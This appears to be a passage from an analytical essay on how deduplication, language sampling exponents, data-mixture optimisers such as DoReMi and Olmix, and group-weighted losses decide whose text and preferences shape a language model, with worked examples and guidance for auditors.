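A developer can also delete the copies but record how many there were. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 1,000 languages other than English. They deduplicated each language across all crawls, saved the number of copies in each cluster, and used that number to decide how often to repeat the surviving document. They describe an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues that repeats a document more often the more copies it had, for example 8 times for 101 to 1,000 copies and 10 times for more than 1,000. Under that scheme, the tax article would outweigh the blog post by 8 to 1, and one more copy of the article would raise the ratio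 to 10 to 1.

FineWeb2 rejected this scheme because the most-copied documents tended to be poor. It measured the share of documents its quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French and most other languages it examined, the filters removed an above-average share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, and a smaller share of those in between. FineWeb2 gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate and a weight of 1 to every size with an above-average rate, and interpolated for the rest. Under this rule, the tax article and the blog post could each count once, while a text with a moderate number of copies counts ten times.

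Models with 1.46 billion parameters generally scored higher after this repetition. Global deduplication itself also helped in most of the nine test languages, but by very different amounts, so FineWeb's result for English does not directly apply to other languages.

*SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every document but samples those with common wording less often. It scores how common the wording is with a simple model of four-word sequences, then weights each document by a power of the inverse of that score. The highest weight is about ten times the lowest. If nothing else removed the copies, the article could lose at most nine tenths of its advantage and would still outweigh the blog post by 100 to 1. A text nobody copied can also lose weight if it contains stock phrases.

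In their tests, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 36.8% on twelve tasks without further deduplication, 37.4% with MinHash and 38.6% with their method. These results support the method as a way to train better models, but the tasks did not measure whose views the models expressed.

### What a large number of copies means

A duplicate count may be a sign of endorsement. An editor who reprints an article has judged it worth reading, much as a scientist who cites a paper has judged it relevant. The FineWeb results give this some support, since text with copies in other crawls made better training data than text without them. Some copies are stronger endorsements. If 10,000 people post the same form letter to a regulator, each has chosen to support it, but deduplication keeps only one copy.

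However, the count can also reflect templates, spam or publishing power. A company that owns 1,000 local news sites can publish an article on all of them with one decision. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with any of 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed on the central government's orders, or with articles from a state-backed news app. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites.

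Waight and colleagues also further trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is good evidence that such text can shift a model's answers, but they did not vary the number of copies or test deduplication. Document-level deduplication might not remove much of this text, because a page that quotes a few paragraphs of an official article can consist mostly of other text.

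The second reading seems the safer default for contested opinions. A thousand copies of one article are not independent of each other, and the number of copies does not show how many people decided to publish it or how many readers agreed with it. The count is more useful for judging whether a page is junk, though FineWeb2's results suggest that more copies indicate higher quality only up to a point.

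### Who loses under each rule

Without deduplication, people who publish once, in one place, are at a disadvantage. With strict matching, which removes only very similar texts, publishers who reword an article slightly for each site can have it counted many times, while those who reprint it unchanged have it counted once. Looser matching catches the reworded copies but also removes distinct documents that share a format or vocabulary. Li and colleagues warn that this affects specialist technical writing, and local versions of a national news story face a similar risk.

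Keeping one copy of each page per crawl favours sites that stay online and admit crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of FineWeb's state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the latest jump largely to independent outlets blocking crawlers. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

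A rough check with the same dataset suggests that per-crawl deduplication gives state media little extra weight. FineWeb contains 79 million English state-media pages but only 21 million distinct web addresses for them, so the average article appears nearly four times. In FineWeb2, which keeps one copy per language, 39 million state-media pages have 37 million distinct addresses. But FineWeb repeats other pages about as often. Keeping one document per address would remove about 73% of its state-media pages, and in the FineWeb experiments it removed 71.5% of all tokens. The comparison is only approximate, because the two figures cover different sets of crawls and the first counts pages rather than tokens.

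That describes the data, not a model's opinions. Nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same web text under different deduplication rules and compared its answers to contested questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the mix of topics in CuraWeb and found that deduplication barely changed it, but a dataset can keep its share of pages about tax while losing most of one side's arguments. A first test would take fairly little compute because the FineWeb team released its test models. Those models are small and haven't been trained to follow instructions, so their answers would be noisy.

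### What an auditor should ask for

"We deduplicated the data" does not tell an auditor which of these rules a developer used. Four pieces of information would:

1. The threshold, including the length of the word runs and the number of buckets, or the embedding model and its cutoff. A cutoff of 0.95 means different things for different embedding models, so the auditor should also see sample pairs from just above and just below it.
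2. The scope: whether the developer compared documents within a crawl, a source, a language or the whole mixture, in what order, and across how many shards.
3. Which copy the developer kept. FineWeb's choice was random, but the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes the lower-ranked document according to a list of source priorities, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules. Such a list ranks publishers, and it can determine whether the surviving copy names the original author.
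4. Removal rates by source and language, preferably with the cluster sizes. If deduplication removes 14% of news and 0.4% of Wikipedia, it has changed their shares before anyone sets the data mixture. With the cluster size stored beside each surviving document, as in FineWeb2, an auditor can recalculate the weights under another rule without access to the deleted text.

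## Setting the shares of sources and languages

After deduplication, a developer decides what share of the training tokens to draw from the stock of text in each source and language. These shares are the data mixture, and they work as weights. In a run of 300 billion tokens, a 10% share means 30 billion tokens. The model trains on every document ten times if the stock holds 3 billion tokens, but on only about one document in a hundred if it holds 3 trillion.

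Developers usually set the shares of languages with a short formula. For sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers, they increasingly use an optimiser to search for the shares that give the best test scores.

### The sampling exponent

If language $l$ has $n_l$ tokens available, the usual formula for its share is

$$p_l = \frac{n_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

The sampling exponent $\alpha$ is normally between 0 and 1. Many papers give a temperature instead, which is $1/\alpha$. Temperature here works as it does in decoding, but is applied to languages instead of candidate tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Gamayun team, 2025), a report on a small model built mainly for Russian and English, gives 1.43 and 3.33 as the common temperatures, which correspond to exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3.

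Suppose three languages have 1,000, 100 and 10 billion tokens.

| Exponent α | Share of the 1,000 billion | Share of the 100 billion | Share of the 10 billion | Weight of a token in the smallest language, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 16% | 3% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 25 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100 |

Dividing each language's share by its number of tokens gives the last column, so a token's weight is proportional to $n_l^{\alpha-1}$. The smallest language has a hundredth as much text as the largest, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ each of its tokens counts $100^{0.7}$, or about 25, times as much as one of the largest language's tokens.

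An exponent of 1 gives every token equal weight, and an exponent of 0 does the same for every language. Exponents in between are a compromise that gives small languages more weight per token than large ones but a smaller total share. No principle justifies choosing a particular value, such as 0.3 or 0.7, within that range.

### What counts as a separate language

With an exponent below 1, the shares also depend on how many languages are on the list. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 200 languages with an exponent of 0.3. English made up 100% of the tokens when it was the only language, 19.38% with 12 languages, 9.94% with 50 and 5.68% with 200. The exponent and the list determined these shares, so nobody had to decide how much English to include.

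Adding small languages under this rule reduces the large languages' shares by far more than the small languages' sizes would suggest. If ten languages with 1 billion tokens each are added to the three in the table, at $\alpha = 1$ they get 0.9% of the mixture in total, and the largest language's share barely changes. At $\alpha = 0.3$ they get 42%, and the largest language's share drops from 57% to 33%.

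By the same arithmetic, splitting a language increases its weight. If one language is reclassified as three with equal amounts of text, their combined weight before rescaling rises by a factor of $3^{1-\alpha}$, which is 2.2 when the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.3. At an exponent of 1, splitting has no effect. The 200-language list that Dag and colleagues used has separate entries for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and for six varieties of Arabic. Linguists and governments disagree about where to draw such lines. In a data pipeline, they usually come from the label set of the language-identification software, so that label set affects how much text each group of speakers gets.

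### Tokens in place of speakers

The formula sets shares by the amount of text in each language, although those shares affect speakers and users. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses MADLAD-400, a web dataset covering more than 400 languages. Hindi and Hebrew each have less than 0.3% as many tokens in it as English, but Hindi has several hundred million speakers and Hebrew around ten million. Lowering the exponent raises both languages' shares. With an exponent of 0.3, a language with 0.3% of English's tokens gets about 17.5% of English's share. But no exponent can account for the difference in speakers, because the formula doesn't include the number of speakers.

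Token counts depend on how much people publish online, which sites a crawler reaches and how much text survives filtering. The Gamayun team found many more defects, such as stray HTML and stub pages, in non-English web text than in English, and thinks poor crawlers, extractors and filters for those languages are a likely cause. A language can therefore get a smaller share of the mixture because nobody wrote a good filter for it.

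The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects how much of each language the model trains on. Gamayun's tokenizer, from Meta's LLaMA 3, uses 1.07 tokens per English word and 2.24 per Bulgarian word. If both languages get the same number of tokens, the model trains on less than half as many Bulgarian words as English ones. Word counts are an imperfect measure too, since languages pack different amounts into a word. At an exponent of 1, this problem mostly goes away because every document has the same chance of being used in training, however many tokens it takes up.

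A developer could instead use each language's number of speakers in the formula. This would be closer to one person, one vote, though bilingual people would count twice and people who never use the model would count as much as those who do. The developer would also have to repeat text to fill a large share for a language with many speakers but few web pages.

### UniMax and the limit on repeats

Repetition is a problem even at ordinary low exponents. In a run of 300 billion tokens at $\alpha = 0.3$, the smallest language in the table would have to supply 43 billion tokens from a stock of 10 billion, so the model would train on all of its text more than four times. At $\alpha = 0$ it would do so ten times. With enough passes, a model starts to memorise its examples and learns less from each one.

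UniMax, a 2023 method, is designed to give languages equal shares of the token budget while limiting the number of passes over each language's data. It starts with the smallest language and gives it either an equal share of the budget or its total tokens times the maximum number of passes, whichever is less. It then divides the remaining budget among the other languages in the same way.

With a limit of four passes, the smallest language in the example can supply at most 40 billion tokens. In a 300-billion-token run, that leaves 260 billion, and the other two get 130 billion each. The shares are 43%, 43% and 13%. The result depends heavily on the budget:

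| Training budget | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 300 billion tokens | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| 2,000 billion tokens | 78% | 20% | 2% |

UniMax gives languages equal shares in a short run and moves towards proportional shares in a long one. A developer who tests it on a small budget and then scales up therefore changes the aggregation rule without editing the configuration. The smallest language still gets as many tokens as the limit allows, but those tokens make up a smaller share of the training data as the run gets longer.

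### Who gains and who loses from upsampling

The Gamayun team compared these methods by training models on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The two bottom rows are averages calculated from their figures.

| | Proportional (α = 1) | α ≈ 0.7 | α ≈ 0.3 | UniMax, up to 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
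| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| Low-resource language | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |
| Mean perplexity | 6.28 | 6.24 | 6.37 | 6.76 |
| Mean loss | 1.816 | 1.805 | 1.811 | 1.880 |

Lower exponents helped the three languages with less text and hurt the four with more. The team kept proportional sampling, explaining in an appendix that "we are more concerned with the high-resource languages". This is a judgment about whose results matter, stated more candidly than most. A company whose customers write in Russian and English may well be entitled to make it. But the perplexities alone did not settle the question, because an exponent of 0.7 does slightly better than proportional sampling if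 each of the seven languages has equal weight.

An exponent of 0.3 gives worse mean perplexity than proportional sampling but better mean loss, because taking logarithms shrinks the damage to languages whose perplexity was already high. Another training run might reverse these small margins, and perplexity per token is not really comparable between languages. Still, the choice of average determines which exponent looks better in this experiment, and neither average is obviously right.

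UniMax did worse than proportional sampling for six of the seven languages, and its gain for Arabic was tiny, even though it looks like the more equal rule. The main text of the Gamayun report says UniMax improved performance on low-resource languages, but these results hardly support that.

### When languages actually compete

How much a language's share matters depends on what the other languages lose when it grows. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the share of English in multilingual models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the smaller model's loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even 60% English did no visible harm. The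 number of tokens a language gets therefore seems to matter more than its percentage. A larger English share hurts speakers of other languages when it displaces text the model needed in those languages, which is more likely under a fixed token budget.

They also kept English at 40% and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. Under proportional sampling, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. With an exponent of about 0.3, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on languages already in the mixture rose by up to 0.1. They conclude that how tokens are divided matters more than the number of languages, and that oversampling very small languages adds a lot of poor text.

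This is good evidence that adding languages need not hurt the existing ones. It is a weaker argument for proportional sampling, because that rule gives the added languages almost no data, so it would be surprising if the others suffered much. With 25 languages, the two sampling methods gave nearly the same loss on English, but English benchmark scores were 50% under proportional sampling and 43% under the other method, which is hard to explain. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from the additional German and French data. That would explain a difference in scores, but the benefit should also appear in the loss.

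Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and estimated how much each language helped or hindered the other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages with a common script tended to do better together. The help is often one-sided. Across all pairs, whether language A helps language B gives almost no information about whether B helps A. For an auditor, a language's nominal weight can therefore be a poor guide to its effective weight. Removing the Spanish text from a mixture, for example, would probably change the model's Catalan and Portuguese too.

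Longpre and colleagues also used 774 training runs to fit a formula for how much more data and compute a model needs as languages are added. Suppose a developer samples all languages equally and wants to serve four times as many without raising the loss. Under this formula, the developer would need 2.74 times as many training tokens and a model 1.4 times as large, or about 3.8 times the compute. Each language then gets 32% fewer tokens, but training on the other languages makes up the difference.

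### An average that hides the losers

Dag and colleagues measured how adding languages affects the loss on the original ones, both in ordinary models and in mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts stores many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can hold more knowledge with about the same compute per token. When they went from 12 to 200 languages and gave the original 12 the same number of tokens as before, the loss on those 12 rose by 0.080 in ordinary models and by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. Some of the conflict between languages therefore comes from limited capacity, and a developer can reduce it by adding capacity.

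They then took a model trained on 50 languages, extended the list to 200, and estimated how much more compute it would take to make up for the damage to the original 50:

| Aim for the original 50 languages | Compute, relative to the 50-language model |
|---|---|
| Same number of training tokens for each | 1.75 times |
| Same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No language worse off than before | 2.32 times |

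When the average had recovered, 32 of the 50 languages were still worse off, but gains in the other 18 offset their losses. A developer who reports that the average is unchanged is applying a utilitarian rule with the language as the unit.

The last row gives each language a veto, since every language must keep its old loss. Here that takes about a fifth more compute than restoring the average, which seems a modest increase, though 2.32 may not be the lowest figure that works. The comparison comes from one setting, with 190 million active parameters, and the gap might be smaller or larger in much larger models. The formula from Longpre and colleagues can't settle this, because it describes a typical language, not whether each one keeps its old loss.

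### DoReMi and excess loss

A developer could also apply a minimax rule to sources, to protect whichever does worst. Using raw losses for this would go wrong, because some text is inherently harder to predict. In the Gamayun experiment, German had the highest perplexity under three of the four methods, and some of that is probably due to the language itself and the way the tokenizer splits it. Sources differ even more than languages do. Code is full of predictable brackets and keywords, while the next word of a poem is hard for any model to guess, so a minimax rule would keep adding poetry whether or not it helped.

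DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023, gets around this by asking how far each source is from a loss that a model is known to be able to reach. It works in these steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as shares proportional to size.
2. Train a second small model, called the proxy. As training goes on, compute each source's excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative differences counted as zero.
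3. Raise the weight of the sources with the largest excess loss and lower the others, so that the proxy spends more effort where it is furthest behind.
4. Average each source's weight over the whole run, and use these averages as the shares for training the large model.

Leaving out the treatment of negative differences, the proxy solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w} \; \sum_i w_i \,\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

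where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess, so the objective is a minimax rule with the source as the group.

Suppose the proxy model has a loss of 3.5 on poetry and 1.5 on code, and the reference model has losses of 3.4 and 1.0. Poetry has the higher raw loss, but code gets more weight because its excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for poetry.

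Subtracting the reference loss solves one problem but creates another. The reference loss is meant to represent the achievable loss, but it is actually the loss a small model reached on the initial mixture. Suppose a language made up 0.1% of that mixture, and the reference model learned it badly, with a loss of 4.0, although a well-trained model could reach 2.5. A proxy model with a loss of 3.9 then has no excess loss, so DoReMi does not give the language more text. The new weights can therefore continue to neglect a language that the initial mixture neglected. Anyone auditing a DoReMi mixture should also ask for the reference model's mixture.

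The minimax rule applies only to the search for weights. Once the shares are fixed, the large model trains on an ordinary average over tokens, and nothing in that final run protects the source that does worst.

### Olmix and the average over tasks

More recent methods judge a mixture by how well the trained model does on a set of tests. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the one that the Allen Institute for AI used while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train a batch of tiny models, each on a different mixture, and score every one of them on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. From the scores they fit a formula for each task that predicts the result of any mixture. Then they solve

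$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D(p, p_0) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

Here $\hat f_i(p)$ is the predicted loss on the correct answers to task $i$ under mixture $p$. The term $D(p, p_0)$ grows as the mixture moves away from $p_0$, in which each source's share is proportional to its size. The constraint limits training to at most $k$ passes over any source, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens in source $j$ and $R$ is the number of training tokens.

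This is a utilitarian rule that counts each task equally. Chen and colleagues count subtasks, such as the individual programming languages in a coding test, as separate tasks. In a suite with one history test and a coding test in ten programming languages, code would therefore count ten times as much as history, even if the designers thought of the suite as two tests. When Chen and colleagues fitted one formula per family of tasks instead, they still gave each family a weight equal to its share of the tasks.

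The $D$ term makes the result depend partly on the web's existing proportions. Chen and colleagues included it because the tiny models' predictions contain errors, and a mixture that follows those predictions exactly does worse in a larger model.

The limit on repeats has a larger effect. As the limit loosened, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. The paper interprets this as a sign that literature had mostly been included because text more useful for the 52 tasks ran out. Few of those tasks depend on novels or poems, so literature gets its share largely because there are not enough pages about software.

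### Benchmarks as voters

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, test mixtures with less compute. They train one model on each dataset and then average the models' parameters, with weights equal to the proposed shares. The merged model serves as a proxy for one trained on that mixture and needs no further training. They score many merged models on nine benchmarks (five for general knowledge and common sense, two for code and two for mathematics) and look for the mixture with the best average rank.

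Averaging ranks is a voting rule, with the benchmarks as voters and the mixtures as candidates. A mixture ranked 10th out of 100 on a benchmark beats 90 others, and its Borda score is the total number of rivals it beats across all benchmarks. The mixture with the best average rank has the highest Borda score. Li and colleagues chose ranks because benchmark scores have such different scales, and they do not describe the method as a voting rule.

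The result depends on what gets a vote. If every benchmark counts once, general knowledge gets five of the nine votes. Li and colleagues instead gave general knowledge, code and mathematics one vote each in their final comparison, and ranked every mixture against 96 reference models. The table uses two of their simpler mixtures, one uniform and one based on a rule of thumb, and adds two hypothetical coding benchmarks that rank them exactly as the existing code results do.

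| Mixture | General | Code | Mathematics | Average score | Average rank | Average rank with two more coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 59.0% (9th) | 18.3% (44th) | 9.6% (57th) | 29.0% | **36.7** | 39.6 |
| Rule of thumb | 58.1% (94th) | 24.6% (5th) | 14.2% (28th) | **32.3%** | 42.3 | **27.4** |

The uniform mixture wins with three votes and loses with five, although neither the models nor what is known about them has changed. The mixture that Li and colleagues found with their own method ranked 46th, 12th and 14th, and it beats both of the other mixtures under either count. But it would lose to a mixture found by RegMix, an older method, by 32.8 to 17.6 if two general benchmarks were added instead.

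The table also shows that, on the same benchmarks, the rule-of-thumb mixture is ahead on average score but behind on average rank. The two mixtures are less than one percentage point apart on general knowledge, but so many reference models score in that narrow range that the difference amounts to 85 places. On code, a gap of more than six points amounts to only 39. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of different scales, but it ignores the size of every difference and makes the result depend on which other mixtures were in the comparison. Averaging scores keeps the sizes, but it gives more influence to benchmarks on which models differ widely.

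### Is there a best mixture?

A developer might reply that none of this is political, because people want models that can write code and solve problems, tests measure how well models do this, and some mixtures are better than others. This is a strong reply. In the final experiments of Chen and colleagues, the best mixture reached the same average task loss as proportional shares in about a third of the training steps. When one mixture beats another on every task, no weighting of the tasks can reverse their order, so finding such improvements is an engineering problem.

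The best mixture from Li and colleagues scored four to six points higher than the uniform mixture on code and mathematics, and about a quarter of a percentage point lower on general knowledge. Most people would accept that trade, but accepting it is a judgment about what the abilities are worth. Benchmarks can measure each ability, but they don't determine how many points of one are worth a point of another. An optimal mixture exists only relative to the chosen benchmark suite. If the suite has no test in Swahili, ability in Swahili doesn't count towards the choice of mixture, however well the optimiser works.

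A company can have good reasons for its choice of evaluation suite. It may sell a coding assistant, or it may weight tasks by how often its users ask for them, which counts each request equally and so gives heavy users more influence. The choice matters more when the sources also differ in the opinions they contain, because a mixture picked for its coding scores may also change the opinions the model expresses, and coding tests would not detect that change.

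Anyone who has Chen and colleagues' formulas can check this sensitivity without training another model. Each task has its own formula, so a developer can change the weights and solve for a new mixture, subject to the usual doubts about predictions from very small models. The developer could count each family of tasks once instead of each subtask, or leave out one family at a time, and see which shares move. If the share of literature or of a language stays about the same, the choice of suite hardly matters for it. If the share doubles when two coding tests are left out, the people who assembled the suite set that share through their choice of tests.

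## Weighting the loss by group

The data mixture determines how often a model trains on each source. A developer can also change how much each example counts by multiplying its loss by a weight.

### Size weights, fixed weights and equal weights

Suppose the training examples come from several groups of people. Group $g$ supplied $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, and $L_g$ is the average loss on them. Then

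$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g$$

so the ordinary average weights each group by its size, even if the training code never mentions groups.

For example, suppose annotators say how many sentences of safety warnings a chatbot should add to answers about medicines. Group A, with 70% of the annotators, wants none. Group B, with 20%, wants ten, and group C, with 10%, wants six. With squared loss, the ordinary average gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 sentences.

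The developer could replace the shares $n_g/n$ with fixed weights $w_g$. If A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the chatbot's users, using those percentages as weights corrects for an unbalanced sample and gives a length of 4.2 sentences. Pollsters make a similar correction. Each label from C then counts 2.8 times as much as one from A.

Equal weights of one third give 5.3 sentences, which is now further from what A wants than from what B wants. The largest group therefore has the highest loss, so equal weights do not make the groups equally well off.

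### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, applies the minimax rule to groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

As in DoReMi's objective, the weights $q_g$ sum to 1 and the inner maximum puts all of them on whichever group does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, solve it by changing the weights gradually during training. In simplified form, each step does two things:

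$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The first update raises the weight of groups with high losses, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

In the example, the losses at 2.6 sentences are 6.8 for A, 54.8 for B and 11.6 for C. Starting from weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, one update with $\eta = 0.01$ changes them to 62%, 29% and 9%, and the best outcome for those weights is 3.4 sentences. After many small steps, the weights approach 50%, 50% and 0, and the outcome approaches 5 sentences, where A and B both have a loss of 25. The developer could delete C's labels without changing that outcome, because C is never the worst-off group.

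Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most birds appeared against a matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. The other tasks were recognising celebrities' hair colour, where blond men were rare, and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives accuracy on new examples for the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

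| Task | Ordinary average | Equal group weights | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Worst-group training did much worse without strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can fit every training example, so every group's loss is near zero and the largest group loss is about the same as the average. Without strong regularisation, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1% for the worst group on the hair colour task. Fixed weights have the same weakness, and their effect can fade as training goes on.

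These tasks have correct answers, and the rare groups did badly because the models had learned shortcuts, such as relying on the background. The results show that group weights can correct such failures while lowering average performance only slightly. Disagreement about warnings is different, because no amount of training can satisfy both A and B.

### The power-mean family

The utilitarian and minimax rules are the two ends of one family. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) compare an action that gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 with one that gives both 1. The sum favours the first and the minimum favours the second. Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, also favours the second, since 3 × 0 is less than 1 × 1. All three are versions of the power mean

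$$M_p(u; w) = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, u_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the weighted average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product $\prod_g u_g^{w_g}$, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

Cousins (2021) proves in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that this is the only family that meets a short list of conditions. These include that a gain for anyone raises the total, that groups' names do not matter, that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that doubling everyone's utility doubles the total. If the rule must also never prefer a more unequal spread with the same average, $p$ must be at most 1 for utilities and at least 1 for losses.

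In the example, the size-weighted power mean of the losses gives 2.6 sentences at $p = 1$, 4.0 at $p = 2$, 4.8 at $p = 10$ and 5 as $p \to \infty$.

Nash welfare is harder to apply because it needs positive utilities, while training produces losses. If utility is 100 minus the loss, the Nash outcome is 3.4 sentences, but if utility is 200 minus the loss, the outcome is 3.0. The data give no reason to prefer either constant, and cross-entropy loss has no upper limit that could serve as one. Cousins shows that minimising a power mean of losses generally differs from maximising a power mean of utilities derived from them, except in the utilitarian and minimax cases. Cousins therefore recommends applying the power mean directly to the losses.

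| Rule | Sentences | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.6 | 6.8 | 54.8 | 11.6 |
| Nash welfare, utility = 100 − loss | 3.4 | 11.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Power mean of losses, $p = 2$ | 4.0 | 15.9 | 36.2 | 4.1 |
| Fixed weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 4.2 | 17.6 | 33.6 | 3.2 |
| Worst group | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal group weights | 5.3 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 0.4 |

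The effect of group weights depends on the exponent. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which uses power means to decide whose preferences to collect, proves that close enough to the minimax end, weighted and unweighted versions select the same people's data, provided the minimax choice is unique. Similarly, in the example, size weights and equal weights give 2.6 and 5.3 sentences at $p = 1$, but 4.8 and 5.0 at $p = 10$. If a developer picks a high exponent and then adds weights to match the user population, the weights have almost no effect.

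*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) compromises in another way, by adding a penalty to group DRO that pulls the weights towards equality. This yields Rigobon's blended objective with groups in place of individuals. Strengthening the penalty moves the objective from the worst-group rule to equal group weights.

### From outcomes back to weights

An auditor may have a trained model but no record of the weights. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, offer a way to work backwards. They treat a classifier's decisions as a good, such as loans, that a planner distributes from a fixed budget. The planner maximises $\sum_i w_i\, u(h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the amount person $i$ receives and $u$ is the benefit from it. At the best allocation, moving a little of the good from one person to another cannot raise the total. So if $m_i$ is the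 benefit person $i$ would get from a little more, $w_i m_i$ is the same for everyone, and

$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

where $k$ is a constant that makes the weights sum to 1. Hu and Chen prove that such weights exist for the result of any loss minimisation. Their existence therefore justifies nothing. What matters is whether anyone would defend the weights once they are written down.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in language X and 60% in language Y, and the languages have equally many users. An auditor could proceed as follows:

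1. Assume a benefit function. With $u = \ln h$, the benefit of a little more accuracy is $1/h$, or 1.11 for X and 1.67 for Y.
2. Invert these numbers to get 0.9 and 0.6.
3. Rescale them to sum to 1, which gives weights of 60% and 40%.

Under these assumptions, a planner would choose these results if they valued a benefit to a Y speaker at two thirds of the same benefit to an X speaker.

The inferred weights depend heavily on the assumptions. If benefit is the square root of accuracy, the weights for X and Y are 55% and 45%, and if it is $-1/h$, they are 69% and 31%. The calculation also assumes that raising accuracy in Y by one point lowers accuracy in X by one point. If it lowers accuracy in X by two points, $w_i m_i$ must be twice as high for Y, and the weights become 43% and 57%, which favours speakers of Y. An auditor needs an estimate of this trade-off, for instance from training runs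 with different mixtures, before attributing the gap to neglect. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same benefit function and that the developer could not have improved both languages at once. If a better mixture was available, the formula still produces weights, but reading them as a preference would mistake waste for a deliberate trade-off.

For yes-or-no decisions, Hu and Chen replace $m_i$ with the whole gain from a favourable decision. Other weights would also fit, because a small change in the weights would usually leave every decision the same. The weights also apply to welfare, not to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), some fixed weights reproduce the worst-group solution, as 50%, 50% and 0 do in the warnings example. They also construct a non-convex case in which no weights do. Neural networks have non-convex losses,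 so an auditor may find no loss weights that recreate the model.

One cannot infer both the weights and the exponent from a single outcome. For example, an outcome of 4.2 sentences fits weights of 50%, 30% and 20% with $p = 1$, but also size weights with $p$ of about 2.4. Pardeshi and colleagues show that one can learn both from enough pairwise choices between options with known utilities, and that the number of choices needed grows slightly faster than the number of individuals. An auditor would therefore learn more by also examining the candidate models a developer rejected.

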